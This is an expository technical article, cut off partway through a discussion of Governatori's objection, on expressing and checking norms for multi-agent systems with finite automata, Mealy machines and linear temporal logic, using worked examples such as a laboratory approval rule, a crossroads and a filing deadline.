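# Checking agent behaviour against norms expressed as automata over execution histories

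## Norms, runs and automata

A multi-agent system consists of several agents, such as programs or robots, that act in a shared environment. A norm is a rule that requires, forbids or permits certain behaviour by given agents, and agents can break it unless the system makes that impossible. Some norms concern only the present moment. For example, one can check a limit of eight people in an elevator by counting the people inside. Other norms depend on the past. Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, mention a norm that forbids performing an experiment before ethical approval. Someone who observes only the start of the experiment cannot tell whether it was approved.

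One way to check such a norm is to write it as a finite automaton, a machine with a finite set of states that reads what happens step by step. Its current state records only the information about the history that is relevant to the norm. Checking the norm then means tracking this state as the agents act.

### One state, two histories

A very small model can show the difficulty. *Controller Synthesis Method for Multi-Agent System Based on Temporal Logic Specification* (Huang and Cao, 2025) defines a transition system as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and action, and an initial state. Our example is a laboratory with one agent and the states *desk*, *committee* and *bench*. The agent begins at the desk. There it can *submit* a proposal, which leads to the committee, *start* an experiment, which leads to the bench, or *wait*,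 which leaves it at the desk. From the committee and the bench, *return* leads back to the desk. Any other action leaves the state unchanged.

A label function assigns each state the set of facts that hold there. The committee state has the label {approved}, because in this laboratory the committee always approves immediately. The bench has the label {experiment}, and the desk has the empty label ∅.

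A run is one complete course of the system's behaviour, a sequence in which states and actions alternate. Huang and Cao take runs to be infinite, though an agent that stops when its task is done has a finite one. A history is the finite part that has happened so far. The trace is what remains after replacing each state by its label and dropping the actions (some norms need the actions too, and then the labels include them). Here are two histories:

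- desk, *submit*, committee, *return*, desk
- desk, *wait*, desk, *wait*, desk

Both histories end at the desk, where the agent can physically do the same things, but the norm allows *start* after the first history and forbids it after the second. A rule that depends only on the present state cannot do both. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Normative Multiagent Systems* that in a static normative system, an action disallowed in some state stays disallowed whenever that state recurs. Such a system must either forbid *start* at the desk, so that nobody ever experiments, or let anybody experiment. A dynamic norm can tell the two histories apart because it has its own internal state. The first history has the trace ∅, {approved}, ∅ and the second has ∅, ∅, ∅, so the norm has to remember only whether "approved" has occurred.

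For this norm, the laboratory could keep the approval on file, so that the desk with a file and the desk without one become different states. But Alechina and colleagues argue that one cannot in general expect the environment to record the entire history. Their further examples are norms against greeting someone twice in a day or making more than *n* support requests in a fixed period. Checking such norms requires a tally, which an automaton keeps with the norm, so the model of the environment need not change each time a norm does.

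### Kinds of norm and ways to enforce them

An obligation can be restated as a prohibition, and vice versa, since an obligation to file a report is a prohibition on leaving it unfiled. Permission is different because no behaviour can violate it. Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe permissions as exceptions in *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* (2018). For example, a general ban on using protected personal data may give way to a permission in particular cases. Similarly, the ethics committee's approval lifts a ban on experimenting without creating a duty to experiment.

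Norms also differ in whether they concern states, actions or patterns of behaviour. A ban on parking at a certain place and an obligation to have a car insured both concern states. A rule that no more than three schoolchildren may enter a shop together concerns an action. The approval norm concerns a pattern of behaviour, so whether a given state violates it depends on the path that led there. Patterns are the general case. In *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018) describe a norm by the set of paths that violate it, which for a forbidden state or action are the paths that pass through it.

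Regimentation enforces a norm by making violation impossible, as when a login screen admits only authorised users. Designers can build the norm into the agent's decision-making or have the environment ignore or undo the offending action. Sanctioning allows the violation but penalises it. This preserves the agents' autonomy, but the system must be able to observe violations, as a speed camera does.

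An example from Dell'Anna and colleagues shows that a sanction can change without changing the norm. Cars on a ten-kilometre road must stay below 15 km/h or pay €10,000, so a car that obeys needs at least 40 minutes, but the designer wants every car off the road within 35. The designer can cut the fine to €5, an adjustment that regimentation does not allow. The set of violating paths stays the same, but more drivers will now choose one of them, which helps meet the 35-minute goal.

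### An acceptor and a Mealy machine

*Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines a deterministic finite automaton as a finite alphabet, a finite set of states, one initial state, a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and letter, and a set of accepting states. The automaton accepts a finite word if reading it ends in an accepting state. In norm checking, each letter is a label, which is a set of facts, and the word is a trace.

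The approval norm needs three states:

- *q0*, the initial state: no approval so far. A letter that contains "experiment" leads to *q2*. The letter {approved} leads to *q1*. The empty letter leaves the automaton in *q0*.
- *q1*: approval has come. Every letter leads back to *q1*.
- *q2*: the agent has violated the norm. Every letter leads back to *q2*.

The automaton accepts the compliant traces if *q0* and *q1* are its accepting states, and the violating traces if *q2* is its only accepting state.

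A Mealy machine produces an output at each step, determined by its current state and the letter it is reading, and has no accepting states. Alechina and colleagues define a norm as a Mealy machine with six components: a set of norm states, an initial norm state, the input letters (sets of facts about the environment), the output letters (sets of action–agent pairs), a function η that gives the next norm state, and a function *illegal* that gives the output. The output at each step specifies which actions are currently illegal for which agents.

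Two norm states are enough for the approval norm. In *q0*, if the letter contains "approved", η moves the machine to *q1* and nothing is illegal. On any other letter, the machine stays in *q0* and *start* is illegal. Once in *q1*, the machine remains there and nothing is illegal.

Now let the agent choose *start* at the end of each of the two histories. Both traces grow to four letters.

| Step | Letter, with approval | Acceptor moves to | Illegal now | Letter, without approval | Acceptor moves to | Illegal now |
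|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ | *q0* | *start* | ∅ | *q0* | *start* |
| 2 | {approved} | *q1* | nothing | ∅ | *q0* | *start* |
| 3 | ∅ | *q1* | nothing | ∅ | *q0* | *start* |
| 4 | {experiment} | *q1* | nothing | {experiment} | *q2* | *start* |

The acceptor accepts the trace on the left and rejects the one on the right. If approval is missing at step 3, the Mealy machine already lists *start* as illegal, so a system that consults it can block the action. (A guard, which maps each history to the next states still allowed, serves the same purpose.) The acceptor reaches *q2* only at step 4, when the experiment is under way. But the Mealy machine has no state that means "violated". Regimentation doesn't require one, but a system that relies on sanctions has to compare the agent's action with the list or use an acceptor as well.

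### Temporal logic

Few people want to write long norms as tables of transitions. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, suspect that automata strike people as too procedural and low-level for the purpose. The usual alternative is linear temporal logic, or LTL, whose formulas are true or false at a position *i* of a trace. It adds these operators to "not", "and" and "or":

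- Next: X φ is true at *i* if φ is true at *i* + 1.
- Until: φ U ψ is true at *i* if ψ is true at some position *j* ≥ *i* and φ is true at every position from *i* up to but not including *j*.
- Eventually: F φ abbreviates true U φ, so φ is true now or later.
- Always: G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ, so φ is true now and at every later position.

The past operators mirror these, except that the past has a beginning. Yesterday, Y φ, is true at *i* if *i* > 0 and φ is true at *i* − 1, so it is never true at the first instant, as *A Direct Translation from LTL with Past to Deterministic Rabin Automata* (2024) notes. Since, φ S ψ, is true at *i* if ψ was true at some position *j* ≤ *i* and φ has been true at every position after *j* up to and including *i*. According to Alechina, Dastani and Logan, past operators add convenience but no expressive power.

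The convenience is real for norms about prior events. The approval norm becomes

G (experiment → Y (true S approved)).

The part in the inner brackets means that approval has occurred at some point up to now, and "yesterday" restricts this to times strictly before now. With future operators alone, it is easier to describe the violation, an experiment with no approval before it, as (¬approved) U experiment. This formula is true of the right-hand trace in the table and false of the left-hand one.

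A permitted action may never happen. A scientist with approval for an experiment may never run it, for example, so "permitted" does not mean "eventually happens". Alechina, Dastani and Logan examine a published argument that linear temporal logic (LTL) cannot express real-life norms, and find that translating permission this way is among its main faults. When they use LTL to classify the runs in the same example as compliant, weakly compliant or violating, no paradox appears.

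LTLf interprets LTL formulas over finite traces, which suits an agent whose task ends. X φ now also requires that a next instant exists, "always" means up to the last instant, and "eventually" means no later than the last instant. On an infinite trace, GF φ means that φ recurs forever, and FG φ means that from some point on φ always holds. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi show, both mean only that φ holds at the last instant. A conditional such as G (ψ → F φ) is still useful on finite traces, where it means that whenever ψ occurs, φ occurs then or later, by the last instant.

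Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, but some automata have no equivalent LTLf formula. For example, a two-state automaton can check whether a trace has even length, which no LTLf formula can express. A norm that depends on counting in twos, such as one requiring an inspection at every second step whatever happens at the others, may therefore be expressible as an automaton but not as a formula.

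### Safety and liveness

How early a violation can be detected depends on the norm. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave the standard definitions of safety and liveness, building on a distinction that Leslie Lamport drew in 1977. They treat a property as a set of infinite sequences of states. It is a safety property if every sequence outside the set has a finite beginning with no continuation in the set. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence has at least one continuation in the set.

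The approval norm is a safety norm because once an unapproved experiment has started, nothing later can make the run compliant, so a finite history is enough to prove the violation. An infinite run complies exactly when the automaton never leaves *q0* and *q1*.

Suppose instead that every experiment must eventually lead to a report: G (experiment → F report). This is a liveness norm, because an overdue report could always still arrive, so no history definitively breaks the norm. A deadline of thirty steps would turn it into a safety norm. The end of a finite trace in effect does the same, since a report still missing at the last instant can no longer arrive. The definition also covers all sequences, including ones that a particular system cannot produce. If the laboratory burns down while a report is due and no state with a report remains reachable, the norm can no longer be met in practice,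 but it is still a liveness norm.

Many norms combine safety and liveness. For example, (¬experiment) U approved requires that no experiment precede approval (safety) and that approval eventually come (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The proof takes the smallest safety property that contains the given one and calls the sequences this adds the surplus. The second property is the set of all sequences outside the surplus. If some finite history had all its continuations in the surplus, deleting them would leave a smaller safety property that still contained the given one, which is a contradiction. Every finite history therefore has a continuation in the second property, which makes it a liveness property. So any norm over infinite runs has a safety part, whose violation can be detected from a finite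 history, and a liveness part, whose violation cannot, though either part may be trivial.

### Origins

The idea of governing artificial agents by rules of this kind goes back to work on social laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz published a preliminary report, *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992), and a fuller paper, *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995). In the fuller paper, they addressed how a designer can set useful laws in advance so that programs written by many programmers can coexist. They worked out the idea for mobile robots.

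The formulas come from program verification. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) proposed a single approach to verifying sequential and parallel programs, based on the time dependence of events. Pnueli's logic had one temporal operator, "forever". Its successors added "next", "until" and "since", according to *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991).

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, supplied the link between the two. Anderson and Kanger proposed reading "φ is obligatory" as "not-φ necessarily implies a violation". On that reading, a checker needs a description of when a violation occurs, which a temporal formula or an automaton can provide, rather than a special operator for "ought". Norms expressed as automata with their own state are much more recent. Alechina and colleagues credit them to Huang and colleagues and to a 2019 paper by Giuseppe Perelli.

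## A norm as an automaton that remembers the past

A society has different norms in peacetime and in wartime, and a computer system may need stricter rules while it is under attack. Huang and colleagues gave norms a state of their own to cover such cases. In their model, every agent chooses an action at each step, and the list of these choices, one per agent, is a joint action. A dynamic normative system has four parts:

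- a set *Q* of normative states
- a function δₙ that gives the disallowed joint actions for each environment state and normative state
- an update function δᵤ that gives the next normative state, based on the current one and on the environment state that the system has just entered
- an initial normative state *q0*

A norm must always allow at least one of the available joint actions, so the agents can always do something. A static norm is the special case with a single normative state, so the update has no effect and the disallowed joint actions depend only on the environment state.

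### Why one state can be too few

Huang and colleagues prove that there are objectives that no static norm can achieve. Their proof uses an economy with one producer and two consumers, in which request rounds alternate with delivery rounds. In a request round, each consumer with no pending request asks the producer for one unit. In a delivery round, the producer, which can make only one unit at a time, supplies one of the consumers who have asked. That consumer asks again in the next request round, so every delivery round begins in the same environment state, *s*, with both requests pending.

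The system's weaker objective is that whenever a request is pending, at least one possible continuation fulfils it. Its stronger objective is that every continuation fulfils it, so no consumer can wait forever.

In *s* the producer can supply consumer 1 or consumer 2. A static norm cannot forbid both, since something must remain possible, and in the request rounds each agent has only one thing to do, so there is nothing to forbid. That leaves three static norms:

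- The norm forbids supplying consumer 1. Since *s* is the same every time, the ban applies in every delivery round and consumer 1 never gets anything. Even the weaker objective fails.
- The norm forbids supplying consumer 2, who then never gets anything.
- The norm forbids nothing. Either consumer may be supplied at some point, so the weaker objective holds. But the producer is free to supply consumer 1 every time, and on that run consumer 2 waits forever. The stronger objective fails.

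A dynamic norm with two normative states achieves both objectives. In normative state 1, it disallows every delivery that leaves out consumer 1, and in normative state 2, every delivery that leaves out consumer 2. The normative state switches after each delivery, so the system reaches *s* with normative state 1, supplies consumer 1, returns to *s* with normative state 2, supplies consumer 2, and so on. The normative state records whose turn it is, which the environment state *s* does not.

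The rotation works because both consumers always have a pending request. If a consumer had none when its turn came, the norm would disallow every possible delivery, which the definition rules out. Huang and colleagues also describe a norm that keeps waiting consumers in a first-in-first-out queue. This avoids the problem because the queue contains only consumers who have made requests, but it takes more memory. Two consumers can form five different queues (nobody, either one alone, or both in either order), whereas the rotation needs two states.

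### Banning actions agent by agent

The Mealy-machine norm of Alechina and colleagues also has states and an update function, η, but its output, *illegal*, is a set of action–agent pairs instead of a set of joint actions.

*Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* (2025), which builds on the same definition, illustrates the advantage of pairs with a crossroads. Agent 1 drives north–south and agent 2 drives east–west. Each can *go* or do nothing (*noop*), and if both go, they crash. A norm over joint actions can disallow the combination (*go*, *go*). But if both agents go anyway, either could have prevented the crash by waiting, so the norm provides no basis for blaming or sanctioning one rather than the other.

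Regimentation has a related difficulty, because each agent still has *go* among its options even though they cannot both take it. Alechina and colleagues note that this mismatch caused problems in earlier work that removed illegal joint actions from the system, and they avoid it by making individual actions illegal. Their norm for the crossroads would work like the traffic light in the 2025 paper. It has two states that alternate at every step, with (*go*, 2) illegal in one and (*go*, 1) illegal in the other. Each agent can work out its legal actions by removing the illegal ones from those it is able to perform. Any combination of legal individual actions is then legal, and an agent that goes on red is at fault whatever the other one does.

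Banning individual agents' actions is clearer but less expressive than banning joint actions. Disallowing (*go*, *go*) leaves three of the four joint actions, but making *go* illegal for agent 2 leaves only two, so agent 2 must wait even when agent 1 stands still. A ban on one agent's action is equivalent to a ban on every joint action that contains it. Some bans on joint actions, however, cannot be rewritten as bans on individual actions, because individual bans cannot rule out a combination while keeping each action in it legal.

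*Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* (Perelli, 2019) had already used norms that switch off individual agents' commands. In one example, two agents upload data to a server, and each upload triggers a download one step later. The norm blocks agent 1's uploads on odd steps and agent 2's on even steps, which prevents two downloads from happening at once and overloading the system.

Pairs also make it easy to apply several norms at once, since an action is illegal for an agent if any norm makes it illegal. Two norms could together ban every action available to an agent, so *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* requires *noop* to be always available and never illegal.

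### Three norms, state by state

**Counting to two.** Alechina and colleagues give a norm that forbids agent *j* to perform action *a* once a fact *p* has held twice. For example, *p* could be "login failed" and *a* a further login attempt. The norm has three states:

- *q0*: *p* has not held yet. A letter that contains *p* leads to *q1*, and any other letter leaves the machine in *q0*. Nothing is illegal.
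- *q1*: *p* has held once. A letter that contains *p* leads to *q2*, and any other letter leaves the machine in *q1*. Nothing is illegal.
- *q2*: *p* has held at least twice. Every letter leads back to *q2*, and (*a*, *j*) is illegal.

When *p* holds for the second time, the machine is still in *q1* and its output is still empty, so the agent can perform *a* at that step. The ban begins one step later. For it to begin at once, *illegal* must include (*a*, *j*) in *q1* whenever the letter contains *p*. The machine also counts each step at which *p* holds, so a single failed login whose message stays on the screen for two steps counts twice. To count episodes instead, the norm must split *q1* into two states, one for while the first episode is still going on and one for after it ends.

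**A ban between two events.** A second norm from Alechina and colleagues forbids agent *j* to *move* during a procedure such as a medical scan. In *q1*, no scan is in progress and nothing is illegal. A letter that contains "begin" leads to *q2*, where (*move*, *j*) is illegal. The published definition gives no way out of *q2*, but one is easy to add. A letter that contains "end" would lead back to *q1*, and any other letter would leave the automaton in *q2*.

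With these outputs, the agent may still move at the step where "begin" appears, but not at the step where "end" appears. A designer can shift either boundary by changing *illegal*, without adding states. The designer must also decide how to handle a letter that contains both facts. The transitions above take the machine from *q1* to *q2* on such a letter, so a scan that begins and ends within one step would leave the ban in force until a later scan ended.

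**Approval that can lapse.** In the laboratory described earlier, approval lasted forever. Suppose now that the committee can withdraw it at any time, which adds the fact "withdrawn" to the label of whatever state the agent is in, and that it can also approve again later. As a Mealy machine, the approval norm still has two states:

- *q0*: no approval is in force. If the letter contains "approved" but not "withdrawn", the machine moves to *q1* and nothing is illegal. On any other letter it stays in *q0* and *start* is illegal.
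- *q1*: approval is in force. If the letter contains "withdrawn", the machine moves to *q0* and *start* is illegal. On any other letter it stays in *q1* and nothing is illegal.

A letter with both an approval and a withdrawal counts as a withdrawal, which is the cautious choice. Approvals and withdrawals take effect at the step where they appear.

The acceptor needs more than an extra transition. The earlier version detected a violation from the fact "experiment", which holds for as long as the agent is at the bench. If the committee withdrew its approval halfway through an experiment, that acceptor would report a violation, although the norm forbids only starting. The new acceptor therefore reads the agent's action together with the facts:

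- *q0*: if the letter contains "approved" but not "withdrawn", the acceptor moves to *q1*, whatever the action. Otherwise *start* leads to *q2*, and any other action leaves it in *q0*.
- *q1*: if the letter contains "withdrawn", *start* leads to *q2* and any other action leads to *q0*. Otherwise the acceptor stays in *q1*.
- *q2*: the agent has violated the norm. Every letter leads back to *q2*, which makes this state absorbing.

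The following run includes an approved experiment, a withdrawal, an unapproved experiment and a fresh approval.

| Step | Facts | Mealy machine moves to | Illegal now | Agent's action | Acceptor moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ | *q0* | *start* | *submit* | *q0* |
| 2 | {approved} | *q1* | nothing | *return* | *q1* |
| 3 | ∅ | *q1* | nothing | *start* | *q1* |
| 4 | {experiment, withdrawn} | *q0* | *start* | *return* | *q0* |
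| 5 | ∅ | *q0* | *start* | *start* | *q2* |
| 6 | {experiment} | *q0* | *start* | *return* | *q2* |
| 7 | ∅ | *q0* | *start* | *submit* | *q2* |
| 8 | {approved} | *q1* | nothing | *return* | *q2* |

At step 8 the agent is allowed to experiment again, so the Mealy machine lists no actions as illegal. The acceptor stays in *q2* because a late approval does not undo the violation at step 5. It would also stay there after a second violation, so a system that fines each violation separately has to compare each action with the Mealy machine's list of illegal actions.

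The same construction turns any Mealy-machine norm into an acceptor. The acceptor has the norm's states plus one absorbing violation state, so a norm with *k* states gives an acceptor with *k* + 1. If any agent's action is on the illegal list at some step, the acceptor moves to the violation state. Otherwise, it follows η.

### What a norm state stands for

A finite automaton has no memory apart from its current state and cannot go back to earlier letters, so its designer must decide what it should keep track of. Moore (2019) treats this question as central to the subject in *Automata, languages, and grammars*.

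The answer comes from sorting histories into classes. Two histories belong to the same class if, whatever happens next, either both extended histories violate the norm or neither does. In the laboratory, the history of an agent that received approval yesterday is in the same class as that of an agent whose approval came a month ago, lapsed and was renewed, provided that neither has broken the norm. The number of experiments each agent has completed doesn't matter.

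Each class can serve as one state of an acceptor, as *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) explains. The initial state is the class of the empty history. If the automaton is in the class of a history *u* and reads the letter *a*, it moves to the class of *ua*, the history *u* followed by *a*. This move does not depend on which member of the class one picks. If *u* and *v* were in the same class but some continuation *w* separated *ua* from *va*, then *aw* would separate *u* from *v*, contradicting the assumption that they are in the same class.

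An automaton for the norm needs at least one state for each class. If two histories from different classes led to the same state, the automaton would accept both or reject both after every continuation, even though some continuation complies with the norm after only one of them. The number of classes is therefore the smallest possible number of states, and a norm has a finite acceptor only if its histories fall into finitely many classes. This is the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

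The approval acceptor passes the test. The action *start*, with no new facts, separates *q0* from *q1* because it violates the norm after a history that ends in *q0* but not after one that ends in *q1*. Histories that end in *q2* already violate the norm, which separates *q2* from the other two states, so the norm needs three states. For Mealy machines, the test compares outputs instead of verdicts. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) defines a machine as reduced if, for any two different states, some input word distinguishes them. The approval machine is reduced because, on the empty letter, it outputs a ban on *start* in *q0* and no ban in *q1*.

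### How much memory a norm needs

The wording of a norm can strongly affect the size of its automaton, as two limits on support requests show. In both, the letters record each request, and the state counts below leave out the violation state.

The first limit is two requests per day, and the letters also mark each new day. The compliant histories fall into three classes, with zero, one or two requests used so far today. The norm therefore needs three states, and a new day resets the count to zero. The length of the day does not matter because the letters mark when it ends. Without these markers, a norm with a ten-step period would also have to count steps. It would then need at most 30 states, for ten positions and three possible request counts.

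A daily limit still lets an agent make two requests just before midnight and two more just after. To close this loophole, a designer might allow at most two requests in any ten consecutive steps. The count then no longer resets at a fixed time. Whether a request is allowed depends on the previous nine steps, and the automaton must also track when each earlier request will drop out of the window. Nine steps can contain no requests (1 pattern), one request (9 patterns) or two (36 patterns), so the automaton has up to 46 patterns to track.

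"Up to" is necessary because two of the patterns belong to the same class. If the only request was nine steps ago, the agent may make another one now, and by the next step the old request has left the window. The future is then the same as if the old request had never happened, so merging these two patterns leaves 45 classes.

Moore's notes contain a simpler example of the same difficulty, the strings whose third-to-last symbol is a *b*. A deterministic automaton that reads the letters *a* and *b* has to store the last three symbols, since each of them will be third-to-last in turn, so it needs 2³ = 8 states.

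The number of states grows quickly with the length of a sliding window. A limit of five requests in any hundred steps requires the automaton to distinguish about 75 million patterns of recent requests, while a limit of five per day needs six states. This is easy to handle in a program that only runs the norm, which can number the patterns with 27 bits or store the times of the last five requests. It becomes a problem when a checker has to combine every norm state with every environment state.

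Finite automata cannot express some norms. One example is the rule that an agent must never have sent more replies than it has received requests. Suppose one history has *m* requests and another has *n*, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and neither has any replies. If *n* replies follow, the first history violates the norm and the second does not. The automaton therefore needs a separate state for every number of requests, which means infinitely many states. A designer can still use a finite automaton if the number of unanswered requests has an upper limit. With a limit of 100, 101 states are enough. But if the environment does not guarantee such a limit, imposing one changes the norm. Norms that compare data values, such as a rule that each reply must go to the address that sent the request, raise a similar problem when the possible values are unlimited.

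Extra memory can lower the cost of a norm even when a smaller norm would achieve the same goal. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* assigns a cost to each set of banned actions and measures a norm by its average cost per step on an infinite run. The paper describes a game in which some fact must recur forever. A norm with *n* states can ensure this at an average cost of 1/*n*, because a longer cycle spreads the cost of a ban over more steps. Adding a state therefore always lowers the average cost, which can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it with a finite norm, so this game has no best norm.

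### Storing the history in the environment

Norms may not need a state of their own, because the environment state could include the history. Odelstad and Boman (2018), in *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation*, show how to do this. In their architecture, whether an action is permissible depends on the state it leads to. To allow for the past, they split each state into a primary state, which describes the present, and a list of all earlier primary states. A rule defined only on the current state can then depend on anything in the list.

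This works, but the list grows at every step, so no state recurs and an infinite run passes through infinitely many states. A checker that tries to visit every reachable state never finishes, even for the three-state laboratory. Most of the list is also irrelevant to any given norm. To check the approval norm, we need to know only whether an approval is in force and, if violations are to leave a record, whether one has occurred.

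Replacing the list with its class solves this problem. The added component then has only as many values as the norm has states, and it changes exactly as the norm automaton does. The objection is therefore partly right, because every dynamic norm is a static norm over pairs of an environment state and a norm state, and later sections check norms by building these pairs. But someone still has to work out which parts of the history to keep, which amounts to designing the automaton.

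A list of past states can also omit information needed to check a norm. Odelstad and Boman distinguish dependence on previous states from dependence on previous actions, and point out that in a deterministic system the actions determine the situations that followed, but not the other way round. In the laboratory, an agent at the committee can choose *wait* or *start*, and both leave it where it is. If a norm forbids even attempting to start an experiment there, an automaton can detect a violation only if its input letters include the actions.

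## Translating an obligation into a formula and an automaton

So far, we have built each automaton by hand, working out which states the norm needs. Mistakes become likely when norms have triggers and deadlines, so a designer can instead write a temporal formula and have a program construct the automaton.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, give formulas for three kinds of conditional obligation. In each, β triggers the obligation and α is what it requires. A punctual obligation requires α at the same step as β. A maintenance obligation requires α at every step from the trigger until a deadline δ. An achievement obligation requires α at least once before δ.

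The formulas also use the release operator, φ R ψ, which abbreviates ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ). It is true if ψ holds up to and including the first step at which φ holds, or forever if φ never holds.

| Obligation | Compliance | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | G (β → α) | F (β ∧ ¬α) |
| Maintenance | G (β → (δ R α)) | F (β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
| Achievement | G (β → (α R ¬δ)) | F (β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |

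Each violation specification is the negation of the compliance formula beside it. "Not always" becomes "eventually not", the negation of β → χ is β ∧ ¬χ, and the negation of a release is an until, by definition. Three laboratory norms show what the results mean:

- **Punctual:** the fume hood must be on whenever an experiment is running. F (experiment ∧ ¬hood) is true if, at some step, an experiment is running and the hood is off.
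- **Maintenance:** after an alarm, the door must stay shut until the all-clear. F (alarm ∧ (¬clear U ¬shut)) is true if the door is open at some step after an alarm, or at the alarm itself, and no all-clear has come in between.
- **Achievement:** when an experiment finishes, the agent must file the results before the next audit. F (finished ∧ (¬filed U audit)) is true if an experiment finishes and an audit arrives with no filing in the meantime.

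The formulas also settle cases the English wording leaves open. The door must still be shut at the step when the all-clear comes. Filing at the same step as the audit is too late, and an experiment that finishes at that step violates the norm at once, whatever the agent files. If no audit ever comes, the agent can put off filing forever. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* defines deadlines slightly differently, so filing at the same step as the audit is still in time.

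All three are safety norms, because a finite history is enough to make any of the violation specifications true.

### The filing norm as an automaton

The violation specification of the filing norm needs an automaton with three states. In *idle*, the initial state, no results are waiting. In *due*, an experiment has finished and the agent has not yet filed. The only accepting state is *violated*, which is absorbing. Each letter is a subset of the facts "finished", "filed" and "audit", so there are eight letters, which fall into five groups.

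| Letter | From *idle* to | From *due* to |
|---|---|---|
| contains "audit" and "finished" | *violated* | *violated* |
| contains "audit" but not "finished" | *idle* | *violated* |
| contains "filed" but not "audit" | *idle* | *idle* |
| {finished} | *due* | *due* |
| ∅ | *idle* | *due* |

On the trace {finished}, ∅, {filed}, {finished}, {audit}, the automaton moves to *due*, *due*, *idle*, *due* and *violated*. The agent filed the first results in time but not the second. Three transitions lead from *idle* or *due* to *violated* on letters that contain both "audit" and "filed". A designer who wanted to count filing in the same step as the audit as on time would redirect these transitions to *idle*.

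The table also shows a weakness in the formula. If two experiments finish and the agent files only once, the automaton still returns to *idle*, because the formula doesn't link a filing to a particular experiment.

### The general translation and its size

*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that translates any LTLf formula. It also handles LDLf, which adds regular expressions to LTLf and can express everything a finite automaton can. The algorithm first produces a nondeterministic automaton. Such an automaton may have several possible next states for the same letter, and it accepts a word if at least one series of choices ends in an accepting state.

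Each state is a set of formulas that the rest of the trace must make true. The initial state contains only the formula to translate. At each letter, the algorithm separates what a formula requires now from what it requires later. For example, φ U ψ is true if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ U ψ is true from the next step on. These two possibilities can lead to different next states. The empty set is an accepting state, since nothing remains to satisfy.

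Let *V* be the violation specification of the filing norm and *W* its inner part, ¬filed U audit. The states are then {*V*}, {*W*} and ∅:

- From {*V*}, the automaton can stay where it is on any letter, which amounts to waiting for a later experiment. If the letter contains "finished", it can instead bet that this experiment's results will miss the audit. It then goes to ∅ if the letter also contains "audit", and to {*W*} if the letter contains neither "audit" nor "filed".
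- From {*W*}, a letter with "audit" leads to ∅ and a letter with neither fact leads back to {*W*}. On a letter with "filed" but not "audit" there is no next state, so the bet has failed.
- From ∅, every letter leads back to ∅.

A program makes this automaton deterministic by tracking all the states it could be in. If only {*V*} is possible, no results are waiting, and the deterministic automaton is in *idle*. If {*V*} and {*W*} are both possible, it is in *due*. Any combination that includes ∅ corresponds to *violated*. The general method therefore gives the same automaton as the construction by hand.

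The number of states in the nondeterministic automaton is at most exponential in the length of the formula. Making the automaton deterministic can increase that number exponentially again, because a set of *m* states has 2^*m* subsets. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* gives the same double-exponential size for monitors of LTL formulas over infinite runs.

Some norms do need this many states. Suppose every sample in the laboratory has a code of *n* bits, which appears in the trace one bit per step after a marker. At the end, a different marker introduces one last code, which must not repeat an earlier one. A formula for the violation only has to match one earlier code with the last one, bit by bit, so its length grows only with the square of *n*. But a deterministic automaton must record which codes have appeared. There are 2^*n* codes and therefore 2^(2^*n*) sets of codes, and any two sets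 need different states, because some last code would violate the norm after one and not after the other. With five-bit codes, that is more than four billion states.

Formulas that refer only to the past avoid the second exponential. φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true one step ago. A program can therefore update the truth of a past formula from the current letter and one stored bit for each "since" or "yesterday". With *k* such operators and one more bit for the verdict, it needs at most 2^(*k*+1) states. The automaton is deterministic from the start, because the program never has to guess what will happen later. In past form, an audit finds unfiled results when this formula is true:

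audit ∧ (finished ∨ Y (¬filed S (finished ∧ ¬filed)))

The bit for "since" is true exactly when results are waiting, so it distinguishes *due* from *idle*.

Some norms still need large formulas. The norm about five-bit codes needs more than 2^32 states, so any past formula for it must contain at least 32 of these operators, and the minimum doubles with each extra bit.

### Governatori's objection

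Guido Governatori, who helped develop the threefold classification of obligations above, doubts that temporal logic can represent real-life norms at all. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues from four premises:

1. Norms differ from other constraints because people can break them without any contradiction. Some norms also allow them to make amends, and their behaviour then still counts as legal, though less than ideal.
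2. A prohibition applies at every moment while it is in force, so the natural translation of a ban on *A* is G ¬*A*.
3. An act is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it. The translation of "*A* is permitted" is then ¬G ¬*A*, which is the same as F *A*.
4. A run complies with a set of norms if it makes all their formulas true.

The test case is a fictional three-section privacy act modelled on Australian law. It forbids collecting personal information (*A*) without a court order (*C*). Destroying illegally collected information before accessing it (*B*) is a defence. The act also forbids collecting medical information (*D*) unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

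A first attempt at translation fails. If G ¬*A* represents the ban, then "the ban is in force and *A* happens" becomes G ¬*A* ∧ *A*, which can never be true, so a duty to make amends would never arise. Governatori therefore introduces an operator for compensation. ¬*A* ⊗ *B* is true if *A* never happens, or if *A* happens at some point and *B* happens then or later. The act becomes four formulas:

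- N1: ¬*C* → (¬*A* ⊗ *B*)
- N2: *C* → F *A*
- N3: G ¬*A* → G ¬*D*
- N4: F *A* → F *D*

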